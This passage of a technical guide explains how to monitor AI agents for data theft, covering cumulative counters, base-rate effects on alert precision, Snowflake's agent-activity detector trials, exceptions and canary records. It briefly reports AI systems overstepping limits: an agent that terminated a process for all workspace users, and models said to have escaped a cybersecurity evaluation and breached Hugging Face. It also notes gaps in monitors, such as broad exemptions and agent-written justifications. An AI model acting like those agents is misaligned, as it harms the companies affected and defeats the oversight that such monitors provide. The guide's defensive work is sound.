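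The allowance determines which increases the counter detects fastest. The course slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommend setting it to half the increase one wants to catch, so an allowance of 45 is best for an extra 89 records a day. An allowance of 89 with a limit of about 234 would give the same rate of false alarms and catch the extra 200 records a day in just under three days on average. But detecting an extra 89 a day would then take about 14 days instead of 10. The retailer keeps the smaller allowance because it delays detection of the larger theft only slightly.

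*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares the counter with a single-day limit of three deviations. The counter detects a rise of one deviation much faster (10.4 days on average against 43.9) but a rise of three slightly slower (2.6 against 2.0), so analysts often run both. The retailer's daily limit of six deviations is less useful alongside the counter, because any single day above 890 records pushes the counter past 445 even from zero. The daily limit still helps if the retailer checks it continuously and updates the counter only at midnight.

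The counter has to exclude the month-end job, which would add 2,555 in one day. Falling by 45 a day, the counter would take about 47 typical days to return to its limit, and the next month-end job would run before then.

The retailer also has to decide whether to reset the counter after an alert. If the counter keeps its value, it may repeat the same alert for days. Purview had a similar problem, and in August 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that its cumulative detection would stop scoring activity it had already detected. Resetting the counter to zero stops the repeated alerts but delays the next one if the theft continues. The textbook chapter describes a compromise by Lucas and Crosier, who restart the counter at half its limit. If the counter restarted at 222, the extra 200 records a day would trigger another alert on the second day.

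### What the counter costs in false alarms

In SAS Institute's table, a counter with these settings raises a false alarm every 931 days on average if nothing changes. That is about one every two and a half years for one agent, or 39 a year for 100 agents.

The first false alarm can come well before the 931-day average. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, gives an example in which the average is about 370 days but the median is 255. The same ratio would put the retailer's median at about 640 days. Even a counter that works as designed has roughly a 9% chance of a false alarm in its first three months.

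The figure of 931 is correct only if daily totals follow a normal distribution, each day's total is independent of the previous day's, and the retailer knows the true mean and standard deviation. The documentation for *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), a software package that calculates such averages, also specifies independent, normally distributed data. None of the three conditions fully holds for an agent's workload.

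Very busy days violate the first condition, that daily totals are normally distributed. If they were, the retailer could use a daily limit of 667, which would raise a false alarm every 740 days and catch the extra 200 in about four and a half days, so it would hardly need a counter. Very busy days rule out such a low limit, and they also make the counter fire more often than the table predicts.

Days are not independent when a storm delays deliveries for a week. Each day brings more complaints than usual, and the counter adds up the excess as it would during a theft. Weekly patterns have a similar effect, though the retailer can largely remove them by using a separate median for each day of the week.

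The true deviation is also unknown, and with 60 days of history, an estimate based on the MAD is typically off by about 15% from chance alone. If the estimate is 10% too low, both the allowance and the limit are too small, and false alarms come about 400 days apart instead of 931, by a standard approximation. The textbook chapter describes a correction by Gandy and Kvaløy, who resample the history many times and choose a limit that achieves the intended interval between false alarms with 90% probability. In the chapter's example, which uses a related chart, this widens the limits by about 15% and delays detection only slightly.

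The 931 days is therefore best treated as an optimistic design figure. The retailer can get a better figure by running the counter on real activity that it did not use to set the limits.

### Checking the threshold on later activity

The retailer fits the median, the deviation and all other settings on one period, say January to March, then freezes them and tests them on April to June. This matches actual use, where a threshold is always applied to days that come after the data it was fitted on. A random split of all six months would be easier to pass, because days from the same storm or sales campaign would end up in both the fitting and the test data.

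Running the frozen rule on sessions from April to June shows how many alerts it raises on ordinary work. Reviewers should still check those sessions, since some may be unauthorised.

Next, the retailer adds exports of known size to the later period. It might add 200 records to the totals for 1, 2 and 3 April, run the rule, and note whether it fires by the end of the third day. It then repeats the test starting on 2 April, 3 April and so on, and with other sizes and durations. A three-day export can start on 89 of the 91 days, but these tests overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 89 separate tests would. They also test only the formula, because the added records don't pass through the real tools and logs. A later section explains how to generate exports that do.

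The results form a curve for each duration, with export size along the bottom and detection rate up the side. If ordinary days followed a normal distribution and the counter started at zero, the curves would include these points:

| Extra records a day | Duration | Total taken | Detected by the 934 limit | Detected by the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 day | 200 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
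| 200 | 3 days | 600 | Under 1% | 56% |
| 200 | 5 days | 1,000 | Under 1% | 96% |
| 400 | 1 day | 400 | 7% | 16% |
| 400 | 3 days | 1,200 | 19% | Over 99% |
| 600 | 1 day | 600 | 77% | 89% |

A single detection rate would not show most of this. The two exports of 600 records do equal damage, but the daily limit catches 77% of one kind and almost none of the other. The third-day alert in the earlier calculation is also only slightly more likely than not. If the measured curve is much worse than the calculated one, the retailer should look at weekday patterns, busy spells and missing log entries before changing the limit.

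### Choosing the limit from its costs

A lower limit catches theft earlier but wastes more of the analysts' time. To weigh the two, the retailer has to estimate the cost of each in dollars. Suppose reviewing an alert costs $60, each stolen record costs $10, and the analysts stop the theft as soon as the alert appears. The table uses SAS Institute's figures for one agent and an extra 200 records a day.

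| Counter limit | Days between false alarms | Records lost before the alert | Yearly cost if the chance of theft is 1% a year | Yearly cost if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 356 | 335 | about 600 | $125 | $365 |
| 445 | 931 | about 700 | $94 | $374 |
| 534 | 2,553 | about 830 | $92 | $424 |

The highest limit is slightly cheaper than 445 if theft is unlikely, and the lowest is cheapest if theft is more likely. Nobody knows the chance of theft precisely, so 445 is a sensible choice because it is close to the cheapest in both columns. The calculation also shows the retailer's assumptions, so someone who thinks a stolen record costs $100 can redo it and argue for a lower limit.

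The retailer should choose the limit before looking at a final stretch of data, such as July, and report the results from that stretch. If it tries 20 limits on April to June and keeps the best, that limit's results on those months will be partly luck.

Current guidance leaves most of this work to the customer. Microsoft's page on custom rules for agents has customers set the baselines and tune the thresholds, and rates the effort as medium. It gives no formula, no length for the baseline period and no target for detection or false alarms, so two organisations could both follow it and end up with rules of very different quality.

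Purview offers more help, though for rules about staff. Microsoft (2024) describes a feature that predicts how many users would match a rule's conditions, so that administrators can avoid too few or too many alerts. Microsoft's *Best practices for managing your alert volume in insider risk management* also points customers with too many alerts to its threshold recommendations. The forecast is useful for planning the analysts' work, but it doesn't show how many thefts are missed when an administrator raises a limit to make the number of alerts manageable. The added exports supply that information.

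### New agents and contaminated baselines

A new agent has no history from which to calculate a median. Some detection products give new staff a learning period. In one of Microsoft's sign-in detections, for example, this period lasts 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. An agent might log in 10 times in its first hour, and even 14 full days may not include a month-end job, so an agent's learning period should cover at least one complete cycle of its work.

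Until then, the retailer can use a baseline from similar agents and gradually replace it with the new agent's own. One way is to count the group's median as 20 days of the new agent's history. If the group's median is 500 and the agent's median over its first 10 days is 350, the starting baseline is (20 × 500 + 10 × 350) / 30, or 450. After 60 days, the agent's own history has three times the weight of the group's. A fixed cap and rules about destinations, such as the Google Cloud rules on exports to outside storage, need no learning period and should run from the first day.

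The baseline history may contain misuse. Suppose the theft of 200 records a day was already happening on 20 of the 60 days in the retailer's baseline. If totals otherwise follow a normal distribution, the median rises to about 453 and the MAD to 92, which raises the daily limit from 934 to about 1,270. The counter's allowance and limit also grow, so when the same theft resumes, a typical run reaches the counter's limit on the ninth day instead of the third. If the theft was happening on all 60 days, the median is 600, and the theft counts as normal under both rules.

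The MAD limits how much a few bad days distort the baseline, but no statistic computed from the totals alone can separate a long-running theft from normal work. The retailer needs to compare the totals with something else, such as the number of records the agent's tickets should have required or the totals of its peers, and it can check the largest sessions by hand before accepting the baseline. Automatic updates need particular caution because misuse that isn't flagged becomes part of the baseline. This can happen even with Siffer and colleagues' method, which sensibly leaves flagged values out of its updates.

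Analysts' feedback can also cause a system to miss a theft. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and marks an agent as risky after events such as unfamiliar resource access or a spike in sign-ins. An analyst can close a harmless case with "confirm safe", which tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, or "dismiss risk", which lets it keep flagging that activity. Confirming an unusual but authorised access as safe may therefore suppress the alert for a later theft that looks the same. These detections also run offline, after the event, and a count of sign-ins doesn't show how many records the agent read after signing in.

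### When to test again

Suppose the retailer updates the ticket-search tool so that each search returns the customer's whole household. The agent does the same work but now reads a median of 520 records a day. The counter rises by 75 on each typical day and triggers an alert on the sixth. The alert is a false alarm, but the retailer learns from it that its baseline is out of date.

A fall in the median is more dangerous than a rise. If a new model searches more precisely and the median falls to 250, the extra 200 records bring the total to only 450. The counter then gains just 5 on a typical day, so the theft could continue for weeks, and the retailer would get no alert that the rule has become less sensitive. A second counter that adds up shortfalls would detect the drop. With the same allowance and limit, it gains 105 on a typical day and fires on the fifth day. Under the same ideal conditions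 as before, running both counters cuts the average time between false alarms from 931 days to 465.

Slow growth in an agent's legitimate workload can also set off the counter. In SAS Institute's table, a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation, or 22 records a day, reduces the average time until an alert from 931 days to 142. A rise of half a standard deviation reduces it to 38 days. An agent whose workload grows by 11% will therefore cause an alert within weeks, even if nobody has misused it.

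The retailer should retest when any of these events occurs:

| Event | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | How many searches the agent makes for the same task |
| A new prompt or set of instructions | Which records the agent considers relevant |
| A new or altered tool | How many records each call returns |
| New permissions, tasks or schedules | Which tables the agent reads, and when |
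| A change to the database or its logs | What one logged "record" means |
| An alert from the shortfall counter, or many more alerts than expected | The agent's normal workload |
| Confirmed misuse | Whether the baseline contains misuse |

For planned changes, the retailer can run the old and new versions on the same tasks before release and compare how much each reads. If the new version reads 30% more, the retailer can provisionally adjust the baseline and restart the counter at half its limit. It then repeats the tests with added exports once it has enough days of ordinary activity from the new version. An outside provider may change the model without notice, so the agent platform should log the model version with each session. A scheduled recheck, perhaps every three months, covers changes that nobody recorded.

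## False alarms when misuse is rare

In the retailer's first test, 50 of the 1,000 sessions were unauthorised, and 68% of the rule's alerts were correct. Misuse is far rarer in daily operation. If one session in 10,000 is unauthorised, only about 0.4% of the rule's alerts are correct, even though it still detects 80% of unauthorised sessions and wrongly flags only 2% of authorised ones. The share of sessions that are unauthorised is called the base rate. People tend to ignore it when they judge what an alert means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

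### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the fallacy to computer security. A longer journal version followed in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The argument starts from four premises about a small, hypothetical computer installation:

1. Its few dozen users generate about 1,000,000 audit records a day.
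2. It faces one or two attempted intrusions a day. The calculation uses two.
3. An average intrusion affects about ten audit records.
4. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms and will start to ignore them if too many are false.

If ten records make one event, the installation has 100,000 events a day and two of them are intrusions. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Bayes' rule then gives the precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate:

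Precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all events that are intrusions and raise an alert. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but still raise an alert. Since b is tiny and 1 − b is almost 1, even a small f can produce more false alarms than true alerts.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of 67%. If it catches 70% of intrusions, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even with perfect detection, because the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. Axelsson concluded that detectors are limited by how well they suppress false alarms, rather than how well they recognise intrusions.

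The arithmetic is correct, so any objection has to be to the premises. Axelsson called the probabilities subjective and asked for measurements. The premise about the officer had no direct evidence, because nobody had run experiments on security staff to test it. Axelsson relied instead on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

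The required rate of 1 in 100,000 is also per event of ten audit records, so it can't be applied directly to sessions. A rule that checks each query separately and fires wrongly on 0.01% of them will fire wrongly on about 0.2% of 20-query sessions.

### The same calculation for AI agents

Snowflake, a cloud data company, analyses about 18,000 runs of its own agents a day. Suppose another company has 18,000 agent sessions a day, 1 in 10,000 is unauthorised, and its rule detects 90% of those. On average, the company has 1.8 unauthorised sessions a day, and the rule detects about 1.6.

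| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Correct alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 360 | 1.6 | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 36 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 47% |

Detecting more of the unauthorised sessions barely improves precision. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, a rule that caught all of them would still have a precision of 5%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate must fall to about the base rate times the detection rate, which is 0.009% here.

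Precision depends heavily on the base rate of misuse, which is a guess. The two lower false-alarm rates give precisions of 31% and 90% if misuse occurs in 1 of 1,000 sessions, but 0.4% and 8% if it occurs in 1 of 100,000. A test report should therefore state the measured detection and false-alarm rates, and give precision only for a range of assumed base rates.

Monitoring with low precision can still be worth its cost. At the $60 per review assumed earlier, 36 false alarms and 1.6 correct alerts cost about $2,260 a day, or $1,400 for each theft found. At the earlier figure of $10 per stolen record, the reviews pay for themselves if each correct alert prevents the loss of 140 records on average. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the break-even point rises to about 1,340 records, which may still be acceptable for a company with large customer tables. These estimates assume that analysts examine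 the thirty-seventh alert of the day as carefully as the first, which contradicts Axelsson's fourth premise.

### Snowflake's trials

Snowflake has been unusually open about false alarms in two published accounts of detectors that use language models to review an agent's whole sequence of actions.

In one account, Snowflake reports a review of 610 flagged sessions from a frozen snapshot of its internal data.

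| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Reviewers confirmed misuse in 3.4% of the 610 flagged sessions. The share would be 8% if all 28 unresolved sessions were also misuse. Most of the flagged work was legitimate, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, but involved steps that resembled an attack. Snowflake warns that these figures don't measure the detector's accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers used a conservative standard. The account doesn't give the total number of sessions from which the 610 came, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate. It also gives no detection rate, because the review covered only flagged sessions.

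The other account describes Snowflake's Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, or DAAD. In a trial on about 12,000 runs by engineering staff, who served as a control group, DAAD flagged three people. One case was real, because an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that looked like network enumeration, the listing of machines and services that often precedes an attack.

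If each of those two people was flagged for a single run, the false-alarm rate was 2 in 12,000, or about 0.02%. But Snowflake counted people, not runs, and doesn't say how many runs led to each flag or how many people took part. The trial also shows that a control group can contain misuse, so testers should check the group for misuse before counting every alert as false.

In production, DAAD flags fewer than 0.2% of about 18,000 runs a day, or up to 36 flags. Because the 0.2% includes correct alerts, it is a rough upper limit on the false-alarm rate, but it can't be used to estimate precision.

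The two accounts may not describe the same detector, so the 3.4% from one can't be applied to the flags in the other. Both detectors work in two stages and have nearly identical names, and Snowflake plans to put both into a product called Cortex AI Gateway, so they may be two versions of one system. But the first account's system, Dangerous Activity Detection, focuses on cyber misuse attributable to a user, while DAAD also covers biological threats, breaches of company policy and agents that overstep their task. Neither account mentions the other.

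Snowflake also ran DAAD for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions by its red-teaming and penetration-testing staff. DAAD initially found potentially risky activity by every participant, but it raised no alerts once it took the authorised scope of their work into account. Because the sessions were authorised, raising no alerts was the correct result, so the trial doesn't measure the detection rate. A detector that accepted any claim of permission would have done equally well. To measure detection, Snowflake would need sessions in which the same staff did the same things without permission or exceeded what they were permitted to do, for example by attacking a production system when only the test system was in scope.

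In both accounts, Snowflake was testing its own product. Three other models reviewed every run in the DAAD trials, including those that DAAD had classified as harmless, and people examined the disagreements. This is a sensible way to check for missed cases, but Snowflake doesn't report the results, and the models may miss the same cases.

### How much testing a low rate needs

A rule that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent authorised sessions produce no false alarm is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

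(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 authorised sessions without a false alarm, and more if there are any false alarms.

| False alarms in the test | Sessions needed for a claim of 0.1% | Sessions needed for a claim of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
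| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The testers should fix the number of sessions in advance, since otherwise they could keep testing until the result looked good. They should also plan for more than the minimum of 3,000 sessions, because a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the claimed maximum, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in that many sessions.

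The retailer's 12 regional support agents each handle 25 sessions a day, so collecting 3,000 sessions takes ten days and collecting 30,000 takes 100. Reviewers can focus on the sessions that raise alerts, because a few unnoticed thefts among thousands of sessions without alerts hardly change the false-alarm rate.

But the formula assumes that the sessions are independent and representative. Ten days in the middle of the month contain no month-end jobs. And 3,000 runs of the same backup are closer to one test than to 3,000, since a rule that doesn't flag the first run probably won't flag the rest.

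Small tests can be badly misleading about false alarms. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) compared ways of detecting suspicious logins on a small test network. They turned the login records into 75 scenarios, 24 normal and 51 anomalous, and gave each a severity score before looking at any detector's results. Wazuh, a security monitor, applied its predefined rules, and OpenSearch looked for statistical departures from past activity. The language models received a written description of each scenario and a list of seven general warning signs. The bounds in this table use the same reasoning as 3/n but are calculated exactly.

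| Detector | Anomalous scenarios detected, of 51 | False alarms, of 24 | Upper 95% bound on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 (88%) | 2 (8%) | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 (69%) | 1 (4%) | 18% |
| Wazuh | 16 (31%) | 1 (4%) | 18% |
| OpenSearch | 13 (25%) | 0 | 12% |

The difference in detection between Llama and the two conventional tools is large enough to take seriously, although the models may have benefited from the written descriptions. The false-alarm figures don't establish which detector is best. OpenSearch raised no false alarms in the test, but its true rate could still be 12%, which would mean over 2,000 false alarms a day at 18,000 sessions a day.

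Henshaw and Karmakar call the false-positive rates low, and 96% of Llama's alerts in the test were correct. If misuse occurred in 1 of 10,000 sessions and the measured rates stayed the same, about 0.1% of its alerts would be correct. Henshaw and Karmakar reasonably included many anomalous scenarios to study missed cases. The scenarios cover logins by people and scripts, so none of the rates transfers directly to agents that read databases.

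A third model, GPT-OSS 20B, returned a usable answer for only 22 of the 75 scenarios, and the accuracy figures for those answers imply that only five were about normal scenarios. Its reported result of no false alarms in 24 normal scenarios therefore counts as correct 19 scenarios in which it gave no valid verdict. The retailer should report such failures separately, as it does with untested sessions.

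### What false alarms do to analysts

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people and interviewed 21 who work in security operations centres, the teams that review alerts. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Of the survey respondents who gave figures, one said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

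In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the network alerts of one operations centre. Over four years, they counted 115 million alerts and 11 known successful attacks. That is about ten million alerts per known successful attack, though many of the alerts presumably came from real attempts that failed.

Analysts in the Oxford interviews mostly used "false positives" to mean "benign triggers", alerts on activity that matched the rule exactly but had a legitimate business reason. One customer sold a type of table whose name matched a database command for deleting data, so every sale set off a database attack alert. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because the attack it detects is a real threat.

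Analysts also make mistakes when they review alerts. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts six cases from their own operations centre. The analysts decided correctly in 83% of answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. The study covers a single centre, and the paper doesn't generalise its results to others.

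The base-rate problem also affects the analysts who review the rule's alerts. Suppose they were right about 83% of authorised sessions and 83% of unauthorised ones. With 36 false alarms and 1.6 correct alerts a day, they would escalate about six authorised sessions and 1.3 unauthorised ones daily. They would also dismiss an unauthorised session about every four days.

### Setting an alert budget

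One practical response is to set an alert budget, the number of alerts that the team can review properly in a day. If the limit is ten, the average has to be lower, because alerts don't arrive evenly. If alerts are independent of each other, an average of about six keeps the team within its limit on 95% of days. At 18,000 sessions a day, six alerts correspond to a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.03%. All the rules share this budget, so if the company has 20 of them, each can have a false-alarm rate of about 0.002%. Storms and sales campaigns make alerts arrive in clusters, so the real allowance is smaller.

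A budget doesn't guarantee useful alerts. In Axelsson's example, an officer who could manage 100 alarms a day would be within budget at a precision of 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The company should therefore also set a minimum precision, and mix test exports in with ordinary alerts to check whether analysts still investigate properly.

Some false alarms are useful because they reveal real weaknesses. Alahmadi and colleagues describe a rule that correctly identifies outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly keep. The alert doesn't indicate an attack, but the old software is still a weakness. An alert is also useful when the retailer's support agent reads all 80,000 customer records to answer a question about one customer. The agent does this because its search tool has no row limit. The manager's request was legitimate and nobody stole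 anything, but a compromised agent could use the same access to copy the whole table.

The retailer can give such alerts their own label, "authorised, but permission too broad", and send them to whoever manages the agent's access. They should still count as false alarms in the test results, because otherwise the security team could raise its reported precision by relabelling alerts, without detecting any more theft. Narrowing the permission removes both the risk and the future alerts, which no change to the threshold can do.

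### Reducing false alarms without losing thefts

*Ruling the Unruly*, a 2025 paper on low-noise detection rules, cites research suggesting that unspecific rules are a bigger problem than gaps in coverage. It also repeats a criticism of machine-learning filters as "end of pipe" solutions, which sort large numbers of alerts after bad rules have created them. That is a good reason to repair the rule first, for example by counting customers outside the ticket instead of counting rows. Some authorised work will still look like theft, as the Sophos data on coding agents showed, and will need other remedies.

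A rule can use more context, such as who made the request, what the task is and which approvals exist. In one case, Moosmann and colleagues rated an alarm about a scheduled vulnerability scan as trivial to dismiss with context and potentially relevant without it. Context also has to be current. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a burst of strange network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had mentioned.

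A manipulated agent may write its own justification for a large export, so approvals should come from a system that the agent can't edit. The retailer can test the rule with variations on its review of the year's complaints. The rule should not raise an alert when the manager has approved the review. It should raise one when approval is missing or has expired, or when the agent also reads the payment table.

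**A second-stage model.** DAAD uses a cheap model to screen every run and a more capable one to reassess the runs that the first model flags. Suppose the first model detects 95% of unauthorised sessions and wrongly flags 2% of authorised ones, or 360 a day. If the second model confirms 95% of the unauthorised sessions it reviews and dismisses 98% of the authorised ones, about seven false alarms a day remain. Together, the two models detect 90% of unauthorised sessions, with a precision of 18%.

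These figures are too optimistic if the testers measured the second model on ordinary sessions. In use, it receives only sessions that the first model flagged, and the harmless ones among them are harder to judge. If it dismisses 80% of these instead of 98%, 72 false alarms remain and precision is 2%. Testers should therefore measure the second model on sessions flagged by the first, and measure the detection rate over both stages, because the second model never receives a theft that the first missed. Malformed answers also have to remain visible. Snowflake designed its detector so that model errors count as failures to resolve, not as harmless sessions.

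**Combined signals.** The company can raise an alarm only when a session shows two signs, such as a large read and an outside destination. If each rule detects 90% of thefts and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, the combination detects 81% of thefts and has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. But errors are rarely independent. For example, an authorised export to a courier company is both large and external. If a fifth of the authorised sessions that set off one rule also set off the other, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.2%, which is 20 times higher than if the errors were independent.

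Requiring both signs also misses any theft that shows only one. A compromise is to raise an alert when both signs are moderate or either is extreme. Another is a "waiting-time" policy, which *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses as an alternative to ignoring signals or acting on every one. Acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare.

The quickest way to stop false alarms is to exempt whatever causes them, so if a coding agent produces most of the alerts, someone will suggest exempting it.

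Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, argues against this, citing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke in through the worker processes that convert datasets. Code that an attacker runs inside such a process has the process's identity, so its commands can look like those of a legitimate service, and an exemption for the worker would also have exempted the attack.

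Elastic recommends narrowing exceptions by process lineage (which program started which) and by the machine's role. For instance, a build machine could be allowed to install packages repeatedly. Even for approved agents, alerts should stay on for the collection of credentials, unusual use of those credentials, connections to unusual destinations, and worker processes that start a command shell or download tool.

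The reasoning is sound, but Elastic gives no figures for how many false alarms its approach removes or how many attacks a broad exemption would miss. It matched its existing rules to public descriptions of the attack, and its replay of the intrusion used mock data. Elastic also sells the rules it advises customers to keep enabled.

A company can measure how many detections it would lose to each exception by running the same unauthorised test sessions with and without that exception. Suppose it has 200 test sessions, 60 of which use the coding agent. The rule detects 180 of the 200, including 54 of the 60, and the coding agent causes 20 of the 36 daily false alarms.

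| Exception | False alarms a day | Test sessions detected | Precision | Thefts missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 4% | 5 |
| All activity by the coding agent | 16 | 126 of 200 (63%) | 7% | 20 |
| Its repository searches, if results stay inside the company | 21 | 176 of 200 (88%) | 7% | 6 |

The two exceptions give the same precision, but exempting the whole agent adds about 15 missed thefts a month, compared with about one for the narrow exception. A team that judged exceptions only by their effect on alerts would probably make the worse choice and exempt the whole agent, since that removes five more false alarms a day.

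The comparison works only if the test includes unauthorised sessions that fall inside the exception. If the test has no thefts through the coding agent, exempting that agent will appear to lose no detections. Even if no detections are lost in 40 such sessions, the true share lost could be as high as about 7%, by the same 3/n reasoning. Exceptions can also interact. One rule might exempt the coding agent's large reads because another rule checks where the agent sends data. If someone later exempts a destination from the second rule, neither rule covers a large export to that address. The company should therefore rerun the test with all its exceptions in force, and give each one an owner and an expiry date.

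## Synthetic records, canary records and synthetic logs

The retailer has to stage thefts to measure how many a rule detects, and it shouldn't use its customers' real details. The usual alternative is synthetic data, a term people use for three different things. Synthetic records are invented records that testers put in a database or file store, where the agent reads them through its real tools. Canary records are planted among real ones, and no authorised task needs them, so any access to them is suspicious. Synthetic logs are invented log entries that testers feed directly to a detector, without any agent reading data.

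| | What it can test | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | Whether the real systems log a large read, and whether the rule then fires | How often the rule fires on ordinary work |
| Canary records | Whether somebody reads live data that no task needs | How many real records left along with the canary |
| Synthetic logs | Whether the rule's logic works, over thousands of sessions | Whether the real systems would write those log entries |

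Suppose nobody has switched on auditing for the customer table. If an agent exports 80,000 synthetic records, the database logs no row count and the rule does not fire, so the testers discover the gap. A synthetic log of the same export would include a row count because the testers wrote one in. The rule would fire, and the retailer would wrongly conclude that it was protected.

### Building synthetic records

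A synthetic record has to pass the same format checks as a real one. Payment card numbers, for example, end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and many DLP rules ignore numbers that fail the check. Only one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes. If the testers gave 80,000 invented customers random card numbers, such a rule would find only about 8,000 of them, and an alert set to trigger at 10,000 card numbers would not trigger.

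An invented number in a valid format may belong to a real person. Reserved values avoid this risk. For example, nobody receives email at example.com, and the United States doesn't issue Social Security numbers that begin with 9. But a well-written detection rule may ignore reserved values, so testers should first check that a single one triggers the rule.

The test table also needs to be large enough. If it held only 500 customers, an agent could read all of them and stay below the retailer's daily limit of 934 records. The links between tables need to be realistic as well. If every invented customer has exactly three orders, the test won't cover customers like the real one with 300. If the links are missing, a query that joins customers to orders returns no records, and the testers may mistake the lack of an alert for a detection failure.

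Some rules depend on sensitivity labels such as "confidential", so the synthetic table needs the same label as the real one. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security alerts, uses a language model to give every invented file a realistic path, an owner's role and a sensitivity label. Its simulated thieves then target the high-value files.

The testers must also be able to recognise every copy of a record afterwards, including one that the agent pasted into an email. They could give each record an eight-digit delivery reference, calculated from the customer number, the test run and a secret key. The reference looks ordinary to anyone without the key, but the testers can match it to a record and a run. Before the test, they should compare the new references with the real ones, because among 80,000 of each, about 64 pairs would match by chance.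 The agent may drop the reference when it reformats the data, so it is useful to mark a second field, for example with an unusual pairing of first name and street. These markers cannot identify totals or averages calculated from the records.

A surname such as "TEST" would make the results unreliable, although it would be easier to find. A detector trained on past tests might learn to alert on the word, which real thefts don't contain, and a language model reviewing the session might dismiss the export as an exercise. The agent could also behave differently, since it may agree to export obviously fake records after refusing to export real ones.

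Rules that match content usually treat synthetic and real data alike. Cyberhaven's *How to Prevent AI Agents from Exfiltrating Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a rule that matches the format of a social security number. It fires both when a developer tests a pipeline with invented data and when an agent moves real customer records. Testers can therefore use synthetic records to trigger such a rule in a staged theft, but developers' test data also causes false alarms in daily operation.

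Cyberhaven says its product, which tracks the origin of each file, can tell the two cases apart. If so, a theft staged from a folder of test data should raise no alert, and the retailer would record a miss even though the product might catch a real theft. To test such a product, the retailer would have to bring in the synthetic records by the same route as real ones, such as the sign-up form.

### How likely an export is to include a canary

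Suppose the retailer plants c canaries in its live customer table, which then holds N records in total, and somebody exports m of them at random. The chance that the export includes at least one canary is:

Chance = 1 − (N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − c + 1)/(N − c + 1)

The first fraction is the chance that the export leaves out the first canary. The second is the chance that it also leaves out the second, and so on for all c. When there are few canaries, the fractions are almost equal and the chance is about 1 − (1 − m/N)^c. With N at 80,000, this gives:

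| Records exported | 10 canaries | 40 canaries | 200 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 22% | 64% | 99% |
| 8,000 | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance that an export of m records from a table of N includes at least one canary, the retailer needs about 3N/m canaries. The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded, as in the 3/n figure for false alarms. An export of 2,000 records requires 120 canaries, but an export of 200 requires 1,200, which is 1.5% of the table.

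Canaries are therefore weak against small thefts. If somebody takes 200 random records a day, 40 canaries have a 26% chance of raising an alert within three days, compared with 56% for the cumulative counter described earlier. But canaries need no baseline, so they work on a new agent's first day and during a courier strike, when every daily total is unusual.

The formula fails when the thief is selective. Suppose somebody takes the records of 1,000 of the retailer's 4,000 highest-spending customers. With 40 canaries, the formula gives a 40% chance of an alert. But if the canaries have no orders, none of them is among the 4,000, and the real chance is zero. If the retailer has spread the canaries evenly across spending levels, two are in that group and the chance is 44%. If it has put 12 there, the chance is 97%. So the retailer should decide which customers a thief would most want and plant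 more canaries among them.

Row limits can also make an export selective. One query in the Salesloft Drift theft retrieved up to 10,000 support cases, and a query with such a limit may return the oldest records first. If the retailer added all its canaries last week, an export of the oldest 10,000 customers would contain none of them.

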